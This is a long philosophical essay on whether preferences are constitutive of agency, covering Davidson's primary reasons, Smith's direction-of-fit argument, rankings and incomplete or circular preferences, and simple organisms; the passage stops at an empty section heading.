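# Whether preferences are constitutive of agency: pro-attitudes, rankings of outcomes and plans over time

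## The three claims and what could count as evidence

To say that preferences are constitutive of agency is to say that having them is part of what it is to be an agent, so a being without any preferences could not act at all. An agent is a being that can act intentionally. Walking down the stairs is an action, but tripping and falling down them is not. The philosophy of action studies this difference between doing something and having something happen to one. *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, edited by Luca Ferrero, counts the distinction between things that can act intentionally and things that can't among the most basic that people draw, and the view about preferences is one proposal about where to draw it.

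The argument for it makes three claims. The last of them has two halves, which need separate names:

- The attitude claim: acting at all requires a pro-attitude, that is, some state of favouring something.
- The ranking claim: acting when goals conflict requires a ranking of outcomes.
- The lasting-preference claim: long projects require preferences that reach into the future and persist.
- The future-self claim: long projects require special regard for one's future self, meaning a concern that one does not have for other people merely as such.

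### What each claim adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup. If she cannot have one yet, she will feel the urge to make it and keep thinking about tea. The attitude claim requires only a state of this sort, so Nora could satisfy it without having any view about coffee or tomorrow.

Suppose now that Nora also wants to catch a train, and has no time for both. Her desire for tea would explain her putting the kettle on, and her desire for the train would explain her leaving the house, but neither desire determines which she should do. In his early work, the philosopher Donald Davidson explained an intentional action by a pro-attitude and a belief that together cause it. Ferrero notes in *Intention* that this account has no room for the deliberation that settles conflicts among reasons,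 and that it leaves out how intentions guide activities that take a long time. The ranking claim is a proposal about how such conflicts are resolved, on which Nora can act because she favours one outcome over the other. The lasting-preference and future-self claims are proposals about long activities.

Those two claims are distinct because a preference can concern the future without lasting into it. Ferrero discusses Davidson's case of a queen who pours poison into the king's ear. She favours a future result, but has nothing more to do once she has poured the poison. She could lose all interest in the king's death a minute later and still have killed him intentionally. Writing a book is different because the writer has to come back to it every morning, and according to the lasting-preference claim, she must still have the preference when she does.

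None of this involves concern for oneself. In *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, Ferrero describes "pure momentary agents", who live only in the present and care nothing for the later effects of what they do. He then distinguishes two ways agency can extend beyond the moment. The agent itself may last longer, or it may exist only for a moment but conceive of and care about what its action will bring about later. An agent of the second kind would have preferences about the future but no future self to be concerned for. A person with a week to live who endows a library is close to that position. So the future-self claim needs its own argument, beyond a defence of lasting preferences.

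### Agents, attitudes and preferences

The three claims concern agency in the standard sense, which is the capacity to act intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry traces this sense to Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe. Agents in this sense also do some things unintentionally. If you intentionally turn on a light and this alerts a burglar you didn't know about, you also alerted the burglar, but unintentionally. Some authors use a wider sense, "minimal agency", which covers much simpler creatures that may have no mental representations at all.

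"Pro-attitude" is a deliberately broad term. Ferrero describes Davidson's use of it as ranging from urges to a sense of duty, and philosophers have applied the term to craving gin, having world conquest as a goal and wishing never to have been born. Philosophers disagree about whether these are all fundamentally one kind of mental state. The term's breadth makes the attitude claim harder to refute, because even a man who visits a tedious uncle purely because he thinks he ought to has a pro-attitude towards the visit.

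Within this broad class, a desire has one object (Nora wants tea) and a preference has two (she favours tea over coffee). How much the ranking claim adds depends partly on which is more basic. The blog essay *Desires and Preferences* (2007) leans towards desire. On its account, each desire gives its object a weight, so that wanting X might be worth 5 units and wanting Y worth 3, and preferring X to Y is X having the greater weight. If that were right, the ranking claim would almost follow from the attitude claim, because weights on a single scale would put everything an agent wants in order, with ties where the weights were equal. The philosopher Armin Schulz, in *Preferences vs. Desires* (2015), argues that neither the structure of rational choice theory nor considerations of computational efficiency can decide which is more basic, and leans towards preference on explanatory grounds. Taking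 preference as basic still leaves a gap between the two claims. Wanting tea could be understood as preferring tea to no tea, but that would not rank tea against the train.

### Rankings, ties and gaps

A ranking is an ordering of outcomes by preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry uses X ≻ Y to mean that someone prefers X to Y, X ∼ Y to mean that she is indifferent between them, and X ≽ Y to mean that either is true, so she considers X at least as good as Y. Her preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. They are transitive if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z together imply X ≽ Z, in which case, if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she also prefers X to Z. If her preferences are incomplete, there is at least one pair of outcomes that she neither ranks nor is indifferent between, and her ranking is partial.

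A choice between job offers shows what such a gap looks like.

| Offer | Pay per year | Days of leave |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 20 |
| A-plus | 31,000 | 20 |
| B | 24,000 | 35 |

The chooser prefers one offer to another if and only if it is at least as good in both pay and leave and better in at least one. She therefore prefers A-plus to A, which has the same leave and 1,000 less pay. Offer B has more leave but lower pay than both, so her rule does not rank it against either. Her preferences are still transitive. If she prefers one offer to a second and the second to a third, she also prefers the first to the third.

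She has no ranking of A and B, not even as equally good. She prefers A-plus to A, so if she were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would commit her to preferring A-plus to B. A-plus would be at least as good as B, because A-plus would be at least as good as A, and A at least as good as B. A-plus and B could not be tied, because then A would be as good as A-plus. But the extra thousand a year does not lead her to prefer A-plus to B, so she is not indifferent between A and B.

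This test relies on transitivity, which is open to doubt for ties. The entry on preferences describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each is as good as the next, yet someone who dislikes sugar would find the unsweetened cup clearly better than the one with 999 grains. A person whose judgements about jobs were blurred in the same way might regard A and B as roughly tied and still say just what the chooser says about the three offers. The rule excludes this possibility in the job example, but with real people it is harder to tell a rough tie from a gap by asking.

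Gaps differ in how far one could close them. Suppose the chooser put a price on a day of leave. B offers 15 more days than A for 6,000 less, or 400 a day, and 15 more days than A-plus for 7,000 less, or about 467 a day. If a day is worth more than 467 to her, B comes first. If it is worth less than 400, B comes last, and at any price in between, B falls between A-plus and A. She may already value a day at one of these prices without having worked it out, in which case only one ranking would fit. Several rankings might instead fit equally well, and she would be making up her mind rather than discovering it. Or she may be unable to compare pay with leave at all, as someone might be unable to say whether the loss of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

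The online essay *How Not to be Stupid* rejects such gaps and treats a person who claims to prefer neither of two things, and not to value them equally either, as confused. The chooser's rule is at least consistent, and it gives a definite result for every pair of offers, even if that result is "no ranking". The ranking claim is about whether she could act on it. She doesn't need to rank everything to make a choice. For example, someone who prefers one of five objects to each of the others can take it without ranking the other four.

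### Three meanings of "requires"

Each claim says that some kind of acting requires some kind of attitude, and "requires" can mean different things. On the constitutive reading, a being without the attitude is not an agent, or is not carrying out the kind of action in question. Ferrero illustrates this with chess in his entry on moral constitutivism for the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020). A player who blunders into checkmate is still playing chess, though badly, while one who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing it.

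On the rational reading, the being is an agent but is at fault. Tubert's *Constitutive Arguments* (2010) discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a person who wants a drink and puts a dime in a pencil sharpener to get one. If she believes that pencil sharpeners dispense drinks, her mistake lies in the belief. If she knows they do not and still puts the dime in to get a drink, she is practically irrational. She has still acted, so she is an agent who can be criticised.

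The causal reading concerns how human beings are built. People need sleep to work, but sleeping is not part of what working is, and a machine can work without it. A pro-attitude might be necessary for human action in the same way, because of how the brain produces movement.

Authors who agree that preferences must be transitive often mean different things by "must". Many economists treat transitivity as a condition of being rational. Davidson thought it was part of the meaning of "prefer", as it is of "longer than". *Desires and Preferences* reaches a similar conclusion from its theory of weights, arguing that no assignment of numbers can make X outweigh Y, Y outweigh Z and Z outweigh X, so circular preferences would be "not just irrational, but strictly impossible". One cannot call the same preferences both irrational and impossible without some adjustment, because a person cannot be at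 fault for having preferences that are impossible to have.

Philosophers who try to derive norms from the nature of agency face a general form of this difficulty, which Ferrero calls the bad-action problem. They usually answer that an agent must be subject to the standard but need not meet it. In Tubert's example, a soccer player who handles the ball may be breaking the rules while still playing, but people who throw the ball around with no regard for the rule against handling are not playing soccer. Applied to rankings, this answer gives a weaker constitutive claim, that an agent must in some way be answerable to a demand for ordered preferences but may often fall short of it. A person with circular preferences would not be a counterexample to this weaker claim.

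The future-self claim divides in the same way. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* argues that the reasons a person will have later sometimes give her reasons now. The dispute over this belongs to the rational reading, because someone who wrongly ignored the reasons she will have at seventy would still be acting, though badly.

### What bears on which reading

A constitutive claim covers every possible agent, so one clear counterexample refutes it. A counterexample must be an agent in the relevant sense and lack the attitude in question, and it is hard to find a case that clearly meets both conditions. For example, some simple organisms seem to act without representing anything in their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency points out that these organisms refute the standard theory, which explains action by desires, beliefs and intentions, only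 if the theory is meant to cover all agency rather than just intentional agency.

A defender can always reply that the supposed counterexample is not really an agent. Tubert shows the problem with this reply in discussing the claim that agents must care about morality. Suppose we grant that someone who does not care about morality is by definition not an agent, and call her an "agent*", who is like an agent in every other way. We have then settled which word to use but learned very little about her. Tubert argues that to say more, the defender has to connect the missing feature with something so central that nothing without it would even resemble agency. The same demand applies to the ranking claim. If the chooser can read the offers, think them over, take B and turn up for work on Monday, a defender who denies that she acted has to say what was missing.

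Theorems about choice give a different kind of support. They show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms also has some further property, but not that an agent has to satisfy the axioms. This matters most for completeness, the axiom that an agent ranks all her options. Standard Bayesian theory assumes completeness, so a result that starts from that assumption cannot also be evidence for it. The rational reading needs a further argument that breaking an axiom is a fault. One such argument is the money pump, in which a trader repeatedly takes money from someone with circular preferences through exchanges she welcomes. The constitutive reading needs more than this, because the person who loses money is still acting as an agent when she makes each trade.

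Clinical cases and experiments directly show only how human beings work, so they bear mainly on the causal reading. If people with a certain brain injury stop wanting things and also stop acting, that is good evidence that human action depends on wanting, but it does not show that all action must. A patient who plainly acted and plainly favoured nothing would be a counterexample to that more general claim, because an actual case would show that action without preference is possible. Findings about ordinary people have less force against the rational reading. If an experiment finds that its subjects have circular preferences, one may conclude that people are sometimes irrational and keep the same standard of rationality.

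How much we can learn from a patient also depends on what a desire is. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. A patient who has lost every disposition to act has then lost all desire by definition, so the case is not evidence that one depends on the other. The philosopher Galen Strawson instead ties desire to pleasure and displeasure, and suggests that people whose injuries have removed their dispositions to act might still desire what would please them. Even if he is right, these people would have desires without action, and the attitude claim fails only if there can be action without any pro-attitude.

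## Philosophical arguments on whether acting requires a pro-attitude

Modern defences of the attitude claim usually start from Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson argued that when a reason explains why someone acted, the reason always includes a pro-attitude and causes the action.

### Davidson's primary reasons

To explain why someone acted, we have to say what about the action appealed to her, not just that it did. Davidson argued that this takes two mental states, a pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that what she is doing is an action of that kind. He called the pair a primary reason. People seldom mention both. A sailor who says she is easing the jib because that will stop the mainsail from backing doesn't need to add that she wants to stop it.

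In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. According to Davidson, the man has done one thing, which we can describe in these four ways. His wanting to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, even though the two are the same event. Davidson therefore tied reasons to descriptions. Someone has a primary reason for an action under a certain description only if she has a pro-attitude towards actions with some property and believes that the action, under that description, has the property. Here the property is turning on the light, and the man believes that flipping this switch has it. He has no belief about prowlers, so he has no primary reason for the action described as alerting one, and he alerted the prowler unintentionally.

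The man's pro-attitude, his wish for light, is general. He could have satisfied it with countless other movements, made at different moments or with different fingers. His belief is particular and connects the wish with the one movement he actually made.

A person can also have a reason for doing something but do it for a different reason. Suppose the man wanted both to see where he was going and to check a new bulb. Either wish would make sense of his flipping the switch. If he flipped it only to check the bulb, the difference on Davidson's account is that this wish caused the movement and the other did not.

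Davidson later pointed out that even this is not enough. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold unintentionally. His want and belief caused the movement, but in the wrong way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, notes that the 1963 paper offers only necessary conditions for acting intentionally. The claim that acting requires a pro-attitude also states only a necessary condition, so the climber, who has the attitudes but doesn't act intentionally, is not a counterexample.

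Davidson supported his account with examples rather than a proof, as Speaks also observes, and his light switch example is less decisive than it looks. The man neither wanted to alert the prowler nor knew that he would, and either fact might explain why he did so unintentionally. To tell which fact matters, we need a case where someone knows what she will bring about but does not want it. Ferrero describes an electrician who turns on a light only to show that the circuit works. She foresees that the room will light up but does not care. Ferrero leaves open whether she illuminates the room intentionally. If she does, a person can do something intentionally under a description that matches none of her pro-attitudes. But the electrician still wants to demonstrate the circuit, and the attitude claim requires only some pro-attitude behind the action.

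Davidson also separated pro-attitudes from approval. He wrote that a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never think it worth doing, even at the moment he gives in. When people say they did something "for no reason", Davidson took them to mean that they had no reason beyond wanting to do it. These two additions extend his account to nearly everything that anyone does on purpose, and make it hard to say what acting without a pro-attitude would look like.

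### Smith's argument from direction of fit

The view that belief alone never moves anyone to act is known as the Humean theory of motivation, after David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. According to this theory, people act on a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, and "desire" covers as much as "pro-attitude" does. The best-known modern argument for it comes from the philosopher Michael Smith, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). It concerns motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted, as opposed to normative reasons, which justify acting. Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, sets it out as three premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows:

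1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire something.
4. So to have a motivating reason is, among other things, to desire something.

The idea of fit goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's story of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. The list and the record may contain the same words. If the man's purchases differ from the list, and there is no other mistake, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they differ from the record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs resemble the record because they are at fault when they don't match the world. Desires resemble the list, and philosophers say they have the opposite "direction of fit".

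Gibbons argues that later writers have extended this story too far. If the list includes tackle for catching sharks and the man is shopping in Oxford, the mistake is in the list. And if someone wants rain and the day stays dry, nobody has made a mistake. So the world "must" fit a desire only in a figurative sense, which Smith tried to explain in literal terms. On Smith's account, when a person perceives that something is not the case, a belief that it is the case tends to disappear, while a desire that it be the case tends to persist and to dispose her to bring it about. When Nora sees that her cup is empty, she stops believing that there is tea in it, but she still wants tea in it and goes to the kettle.

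There are exceptions on both sides. Gibbons points out that someone who hopes her team won last night stops hoping when she hears that it lost, and does not try to change the result. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, adds Amartya Sen's finding that Indian women rated their health better than men rated theirs, although they were no healthier. Sen suggested that the women had become content with poor health because they knew health care was harder for them to get. Law interprets this as a desire that faded once it had no prospect of satisfaction. For belief, Law uses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. A teacher who has measured the lines still believes they are equal while perceiving them as unequal.

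Smith wrote only that beliefs "tend" to disappear, and a tendency can exist without showing itself, as sugar is still soluble in water that can dissolve no more. Law replies that we have no reason to ascribe even a tendency to the teacher's belief. A better repair replaces perception with evidence. The teacher would change her mind if a second ruler gave different lengths, so her belief depends on evidence, whereas a desire for cake does not depend in that way on evidence about whether one has any. Law accepts this. The difference between believing and desiring is real, but it does not prove Smith's conclusion.

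Critics object that "a state that the world must fit" means different things in the premise about goals and the premise about desires. Take again the man who visits his tedious uncle purely because he thinks he ought to, and suppose he thinks so because the uncle is ill. If the phrase means a state that disposes someone to change the world, then the man is in such a state, because he has the goal of making the visit. But Smith's opponents may say that this state is the man's belief that he ought to go, and the premise that every such state is a desire merely contradicts them. If the phrase instead means a state that does not depend on evidence, then every such state is plausibly a desire, or at least not a belief. But the premise about goals is now in doubt, because the man would drop his belief, and the visit with it, if he learned that his uncle was well. Neither meaning makes both premises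 true without assuming what Smith set out to prove.

Gibbons makes a similar point about attempts to repair Smith's test. One possible repair, that desires dispose people to act and beliefs do not, is the Humean theory itself, so it cannot be an argument for that theory. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply published in *Mind* the same year as Smith's paper, had already credited Smith with clarifying the debate but denied that his arguments could settle it.

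Some of Smith's opponents propose that a single state, sometimes called a "besire", can be both a belief and a desire. Smith considered this incoherent, because such a state would have to both disappear and persist when the person perceived that its content was false. Law credits M. O. Little with the reply that the state could have two contents. The uncle's visitor could be in one state that represents it as true that he ought to go and disposes him to go. Noticing that he has not yet gone gives him no evidence that he needn't go, so the state would not tend to disappear.

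Law argues that even a state with one content could have both directions of fit. If someone offers you a fortune for believing that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage it, the evidence against the belief is a reason to give it up and the reward is a reason to keep it. There is no contradiction, because these are reasons of different kinds. The example shows that two sets of standards can apply to one state, but not that any state actually functions as both a belief and a desire, and Law concludes only that Smith has not ruled one out. In any case, besires would not count against the attitude claim. A state that is both a belief and a desire is still a pro-attitude, so if the visitor acts on one, he acts on a pro-attitude.

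### Whether a belief can move someone by itself

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), distinguished desires that simply come over us, such as hunger, from desires that we have because we have seen a reason. Gibbons discusses a case of Nagel's in which you believe that you will want something tomorrow that you do not want today. Say it is milk, and you go to the shop this evening. Someone who saw you could truly say that you wanted to have milk in the house, but Nagel held that this desire merely follows from your being moved by the thought of tomorrow. We say that anyone who acts for a reason wants to do what she does, so we can always find a desire, but this does not show that the desire helped to produce the action.

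If Nagel is right, agents always have pro-attitudes, but the attitudes may be by-products, just as a fire always produces smoke but does not need it to burn. This undermines the attitude claim as Davidson would defend it, because he holds that the primary reason, which includes a pro-attitude, causes the action.

Smith answered that your belief about tomorrow gives you a normative reason to buy milk, not a motivating one. Gibbons finds this hard to reconcile with what Smith says about normative reasons elsewhere. In one of Smith's examples, he wants to buy a Picasso and is standing in front of one without knowing it, so he has a normative reason to buy the painting. A normative reason here is a fact about what would be desirable, whether or not anyone is aware of it. Your belief about what you will want is not such a fact, because it can be mistaken. But the belief does make sense of your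 trip to the shop, which is what a motivating reason is supposed to do.

Another Humean reply is that the new desire came from one you already had, perhaps a standing wish that your later wants be met. *A Defence of a Humean View of Motivation* takes this line. It holds that any motivated desire comes from earlier desires and beliefs, so Humeans never have to explain how a belief alone could produce a desire. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, gives the most detailed version of the theory and divides it into two theses. The first is that action requires a desire, but no mental states beyond a desire and a means-end belief. The second, which he calls "Desire Out? Desire In!", is that reasoning can change our desires only if it starts from a desire.

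Only the thesis about what action requires matters to the attitude claim. If your belief about tomorrow produced a new desire for milk, and that desire made you go to the shop, you acted on a pro-attitude, wherever the desire came from. Smith thinks that a belief about what one would want if one were fully rational can create a new desire, which makes him, as Sinhababu remarks, a Humean about action but not about reasoning. So the attitude claim is threatened only if a belief can cause an action with no desire in between, or with a desire that plays no part in causing the action.

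Sinhababu argues that desires are not idle, because they have further effects that we can look for. On his account, someone with a desire necessarily feels pleasure when its satisfaction comes to seem more likely, or when she vividly imagines it, and displeasure in the opposite cases. Humeans can use this account to respond to Stephen Darwall's example of Roberta, who has led a sheltered life. She sees a film about the hardships of textile workers, is dismayed, and begins campaigning on their behalf. Darwall holds that she had no earlier desire that explains her campaigning. But if she already wanted people not to suffer, we would expect a vivid film of suffering to dismay her, as it did. If the film gave her only new beliefs, her dismay needs a separate explanation. Darwall could reply that she was dismayed because she saw that the suffering was bad. The choice between the two accounts would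 then depend on which explains more of what people feel and do.

T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that a rational person's judgement that something is a reason to act can move her to act without a separate desire. He noted that people can set considerations aside. Someone appointing a new colleague may decide that her friendship with one candidate is no reason to choose him, and then give it no weight, however fond of him she is. If desires simply differed in strength, one might expect her fondness to keep influencing her. Sinhababu replies that Humeans can explain this kind of deliberation in terms of desires and beliefs, and more simply than Scanlon can. A Humean might say, for example, that the person making the appointment wants it to be fair and believes that weighing the friendship would be unfair.

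In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) makes a partial concession to philosophers, most recently Nathan Howard and Mark Schroeder, who think that motivating reasons are considerations and not states of mind. He still holds that pairs of desires and means-end beliefs explain what we do. But a person who helps someone in need is usually thinking about the need, not about her own desire to help, and Smith accepts that the need also motivates her. He puts the need in the foreground and the desire in the background, and argues that the need moves her only because of the desire. He adds that only agents who can deliberate have considerations in the foreground, so we need desires and beliefs anyway to explain what other agents do.

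Smith argues against Scanlon that people can be moved by things that do not seem to them to be good reasons. A perverse agent may do something because of the features that she thinks count against it. This is a good objection to the view that people act only on what they take to be reasons, but it does not show that a judgement about reasons never moves anyone by itself. The existence of agents who cannot deliberate does not show this either, since creatures that never judge anything could act on desires even if human beings sometimes acted on judgements alone.

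Gibbons comes closest to describing an action that needs no desire. He compares the step from believing that it is raining to taking an umbrella with the step from believing that you ought to do something to doing it. Whether taking the umbrella is reasonable depends on your other mental states, such as whether you mind getting wet. But if you are convinced that, all things considered, you ought to see a doctor, going does not seem to require a further wish to be reasonable. Gibbons takes the Humean theory to be about which steps of this kind are reasonable, so a single reasonable step from beliefs alone to action would refute it.

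This argument bears on the rational reading of the attitude claim. A Humean could grant that the step is reasonable and still hold that human beings only ever take it because they want to do what they ought. Sinhababu argues that Humeans explain human deliberation better than their rivals do. That argument, like the evidence from patients who stop acting spontaneously after brain damage, bears only on the causal reading.

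### The man who turns on radios

A pro-attitude might amount to little more than a disposition to act. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, doesn't mind silence, and sees nothing good in a radio's being on. Quinn denied that this disposition could give him any reason to turn on radios, and concluded that a desire makes sense of an action only if what the person desires seems good to them in some way.

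Smith's test still counts the man's state as a desire, because the state persists when he sees that a radio is off, and he turns the radio on. Whether he acts depends on details that we have to supply. If his hand just shoots out whenever a radio is within reach, he resembles someone with a tic, and we would not say that he is doing anything intentionally. But if he fetches a chair to reach a radio on a high shelf, and looks for a socket when he finds one unplugged, he is taking means to an end that he can tell us about, and it would be odd to deny that he is acting.

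So if the man is clearly an agent, he also has a goal, and in that thin sense he has a pro-attitude. But he lacks anything we would ordinarily call favouring. On Sinhababu's account he might not have a desire either, because we aren't told that he is pleased at the prospect of another radio coming on or frustrated when someone stops him. If he feels neither, Sinhababu must either deny that he acts or give up the thesis that action requires a desire.

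David Velleman argues that intentional action need not aim at something that seems good. In his view, to desire something is to treat it as something to be brought about, much as to believe something is to treat it as true, and people can desire something in this sense without thinking it good. He has in mind disaffected or perverse people, such as an author in despair who burns a manuscript precisely because it was worth keeping. Unlike Quinn's man, she cares intensely about what she is doing. Her case counts against equating pro-attitudes with approval, but not against the claim that acting requires a pro-attitude, because she plainly wants to burn the manuscript.

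### If the claim is true by definition

The attitude claim is hard to refute because it is so broad, but this also makes it less informative. Gibbons presents the problem as a choice for the Humean. Suppose you go to the shop because of your beliefs about tomorrow, and the Humean says that you did not go intentionally. He may mean that it was unreasonable to go on the basis of those beliefs, which we can dispute. Or he may mean that the trip was not intentional because no desire caused it. Then his theory amounts to the claim that "reasons that involve desires involve desires", which is true but uninformative.

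Watzl, in *Self-control, attention, and how to live without special motivational powers*, finds the same problem in the principle that people who act intentionally choose the option they prefer. Some economists define a person's preferences by what she chooses, which makes the principle true by definition. But preferences defined this way only summarise her behaviour, and Watzl argues that we should instead treat them as mental states that explain it. The principle then fails, in his view, because a woman who would rather have a cookie than go for a run can turn her attention away from the cookie and go for the run. Watzl still traces all motivation to states such as desires, so he agrees with the attitude claim, but he denies that desires and beliefs are all we need to explain action.

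Pro-attitudes, too, can be treated either as a summary of what someone does or as an explanation of it. If we credit someone with a pro-attitude simply because she acted, we cannot then use it to explain her action. A Humean comes close to doing this if he answers every apparent counterexample by supposing that the person has a desire she has not noticed. The claim that acting requires a pro-attitude can mean several things, and how strong it is and what could refute it depend on which meaning its defender chooses.

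| What a pro-attitude is | Who would be a counterexample |
|---|---|
| Any state that disposes someone to pursue something | Someone who acts intentionally with no goal at all |
| Such a state, if it is separate from every belief | The uncle's visitor, if his belief that he ought to go moves him by itself |
| Such a state, if it also brings pleasure at the prospect | The man who turns on radios, if he feels nothing about them |
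| A state in which the object seems good | The man who turns on radios, and the author who burns her manuscript |

No example discussed so far refutes the claim that acting requires a pro-attitude in its weakest sense, where a pro-attitude is only a disposition to act. People hum and doodle without any further purpose, but a person who hums on purpose is at least disposed to hum. The other senses require more of an agent's mind, and someone could imagine an agent who lacks what they require. The weakest sense does not support the ranking claim, since a disposition to turn on radios does not settle which of two radios to turn on.

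### Simple organisms and machines

Even the weakest version excludes behaviour that starts as soon as a creature registers a fact, with no state that sets a goal. Many simple organisms may behave this way. The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards sugar by comparing the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago and changing direction less often when it is rising. On one definition of minimal agency, such an organism is an agent, whether or not it has desires, because it keeps itself distinct from its surroundings and regulates its exchanges with them in ways that help it survive.

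One could reply that sugar is good for the bacterium and that swimming towards it is a primitive way of favouring it. This would preserve the claim that acting requires a pro-attitude by widening "pro-attitude" again, so that it includes a chemical mechanism. Denying that bacteria have intentional agency is simpler, but defenders of the claim would then need to give the kind of explanation Tubert asks for and say why the boundary belongs there.

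O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, tries to give such an explanation using the example of a bee. She supposes that registering nearby nectar directly triggers the bee's flight, without any desire to get there. The flight has a purpose and the bee's information guides it. But if a barrier stood in the way, the bee would keep trying, however much evidence it had that it could not get through. O'Brien compares it with the *Sphex* wasp, notorious for repeating a routine when it no longer serves any purpose. She argues that an intentional agent must be capable of more flexible behaviour, and that a state like desire helps make this possible. If the bee wanted the nectar, the desire could stop motivating it when it registered that the nectar was out of reach, and the bee could stop trying.

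This is more than a choice of words, because O'Brien gives the desire a function. It is less clear that only a desire could serve that function. A bee might be built so that nectar triggered flight only when the way was clear, and it would then stop at the barrier without wanting anything. Each new obstacle would need another such trigger, whereas a creature with a goal could use whatever it learned to find another route. Still, on a purely dispositional account like Smith's, a bee with enough triggers might be no different from a bee with a goal, since a creature that reliably finds its way round obstacles to nectar is disposed to bring it about that it reaches the nectar.

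Smith's recent description of agents does not help settle whether acting requires a pro-attitude, because it excludes beings without desires by stipulation. He characterises the agents that interest him, reflective ones like us, by their capacities to know what the world is like and to satisfy their desires in it, and then argues from this to claims about ideal agents.

O'Brien's other examples suggest that intentional agency requires much less than reflection. A cat stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog approaching and retreats to watch from a distance. O'Brien supposes that the cat can't judge that crossing the dog's path would be a mistake, or see itself as choosing between options. It finds the pigeon attractive and the dog threatening, and this leads directly to what it does. A hungry child reaching for her friend's apple, by contrast, can stop because she thinks it would be wrong to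 take it. O'Brien gives reasons for counting both as intentional agents, though the child is a more sophisticated kind. If she is right, an agent need not be able to judge that anything is a reason, and the cat has pro-attitudes without any such judgements.

O'Brien also asks whether having states like desire would be enough to make something an agent. She imagines a complex computer whose designer has given it a desire-like state and arranged that, in certain conditions, it has an 80 per cent chance of suppressing the state and a 20 per cent chance of being guided by it. The designer has therefore not settled what the computer will do on any particular occasion. O'Brien doubts that this makes the computer an agent, because it is not clear that the computer itself controls anything, as opposed to being a place where one event causes another. Philosophers who explain action by mental causes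 reply that the example leaves out too much psychology. They say that a person's desires and beliefs are her own thoughts, and that they guide a movement while it is under way as well as starting it.

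## Philosophical arguments on whether trade-offs require a ranking

Nora wants to drink her tea and catch her train, but she has time for only one. Either desire is enough to satisfy the attitude claim. Having both desires, however, does not by itself determine which takes priority, and she may have no preference between the tea and the train.

If she acts, something has broken the deadlock, but it need not be a ranking. She might toss a coin, or act on whichever desire is on her mind at the time. O'Brien's cat retreats from the dog because the threat outweighs the attraction of the pigeon. We can describe this as one force overcoming another, without supposing that the cat compares two outcomes. So the claim that trade-offs require a ranking needs a separate argument.

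### Three strengths of the claim

A defender of the ranking claim could mean any of three things:

- The momentary version: an agent whose goals conflict prefers the option she takes to the one she gives up, or is at least indifferent between them, when she chooses.
- The no-cycles version: her preferences also never run in a circle, as they would if she preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.
- The complete version: her preferences have no gaps at all, and they are transitive.

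The momentary version concerns only the options in front of the agent. The no-cycles version concerns how her preferences fit together, but it allows gaps. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but has no view about A and C has preferences that are neither circular nor transitive. The complete version has to mention transitivity because a person could have a preference about every pair of outcomes and still have circular preferences.

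### Whether desires already contain a ranking

If every desire came with a weight, as *Desires and Preferences* proposes, an agent with desires would already have a ranking. Decision theorists usually start instead from a person's preferences between options and, if these satisfy certain axioms, calculate numbers that represent how strongly she desires each outcome. On this approach, strengths of desire summarise her preferences and cannot explain them.

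Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, gives reasons to think that preferences between options are not basic. People facing a difficult choice usually consider what counts for and against each option before forming a preference. As an explanation of why someone took one flat over another, "she preferred it" tells us almost nothing, whereas "it was quieter" might tell us a lot. People can also get their preferences wrong by their own standards. If someone prefers an option that she considers worse in one respect and better in none, we can call this a mistake only if her preference was supposed to reflect other attitudes.

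Thoma calls these other attitudes partial because they concern one feature of an option. Some of them are comparative, such as preferring less pain to more, so her argument does not imply that desires with a single object are basic. According to her argument, though, a ranking may fail to appear at the step from attitudes about features to a preference between whole options.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this can happen. A woman is choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Suppose the numbers below measure how attractive each ball is to her, and that she notices a difference of two points but not of one.

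| Box | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a woman compares three boxes of colored balls, two at a time. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because the only difference she notices is that box 1 has the nicer red ball. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. She has a good reason for each preference, yet together they form a circle. If she could add up the exact weights, she would find that the boxes tie. Her circular preferences still guide her choice of box, even if, as a defender of weights could say, the tie is her real ranking and she has failed to notice it.

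### Whether choosing expresses a ranking

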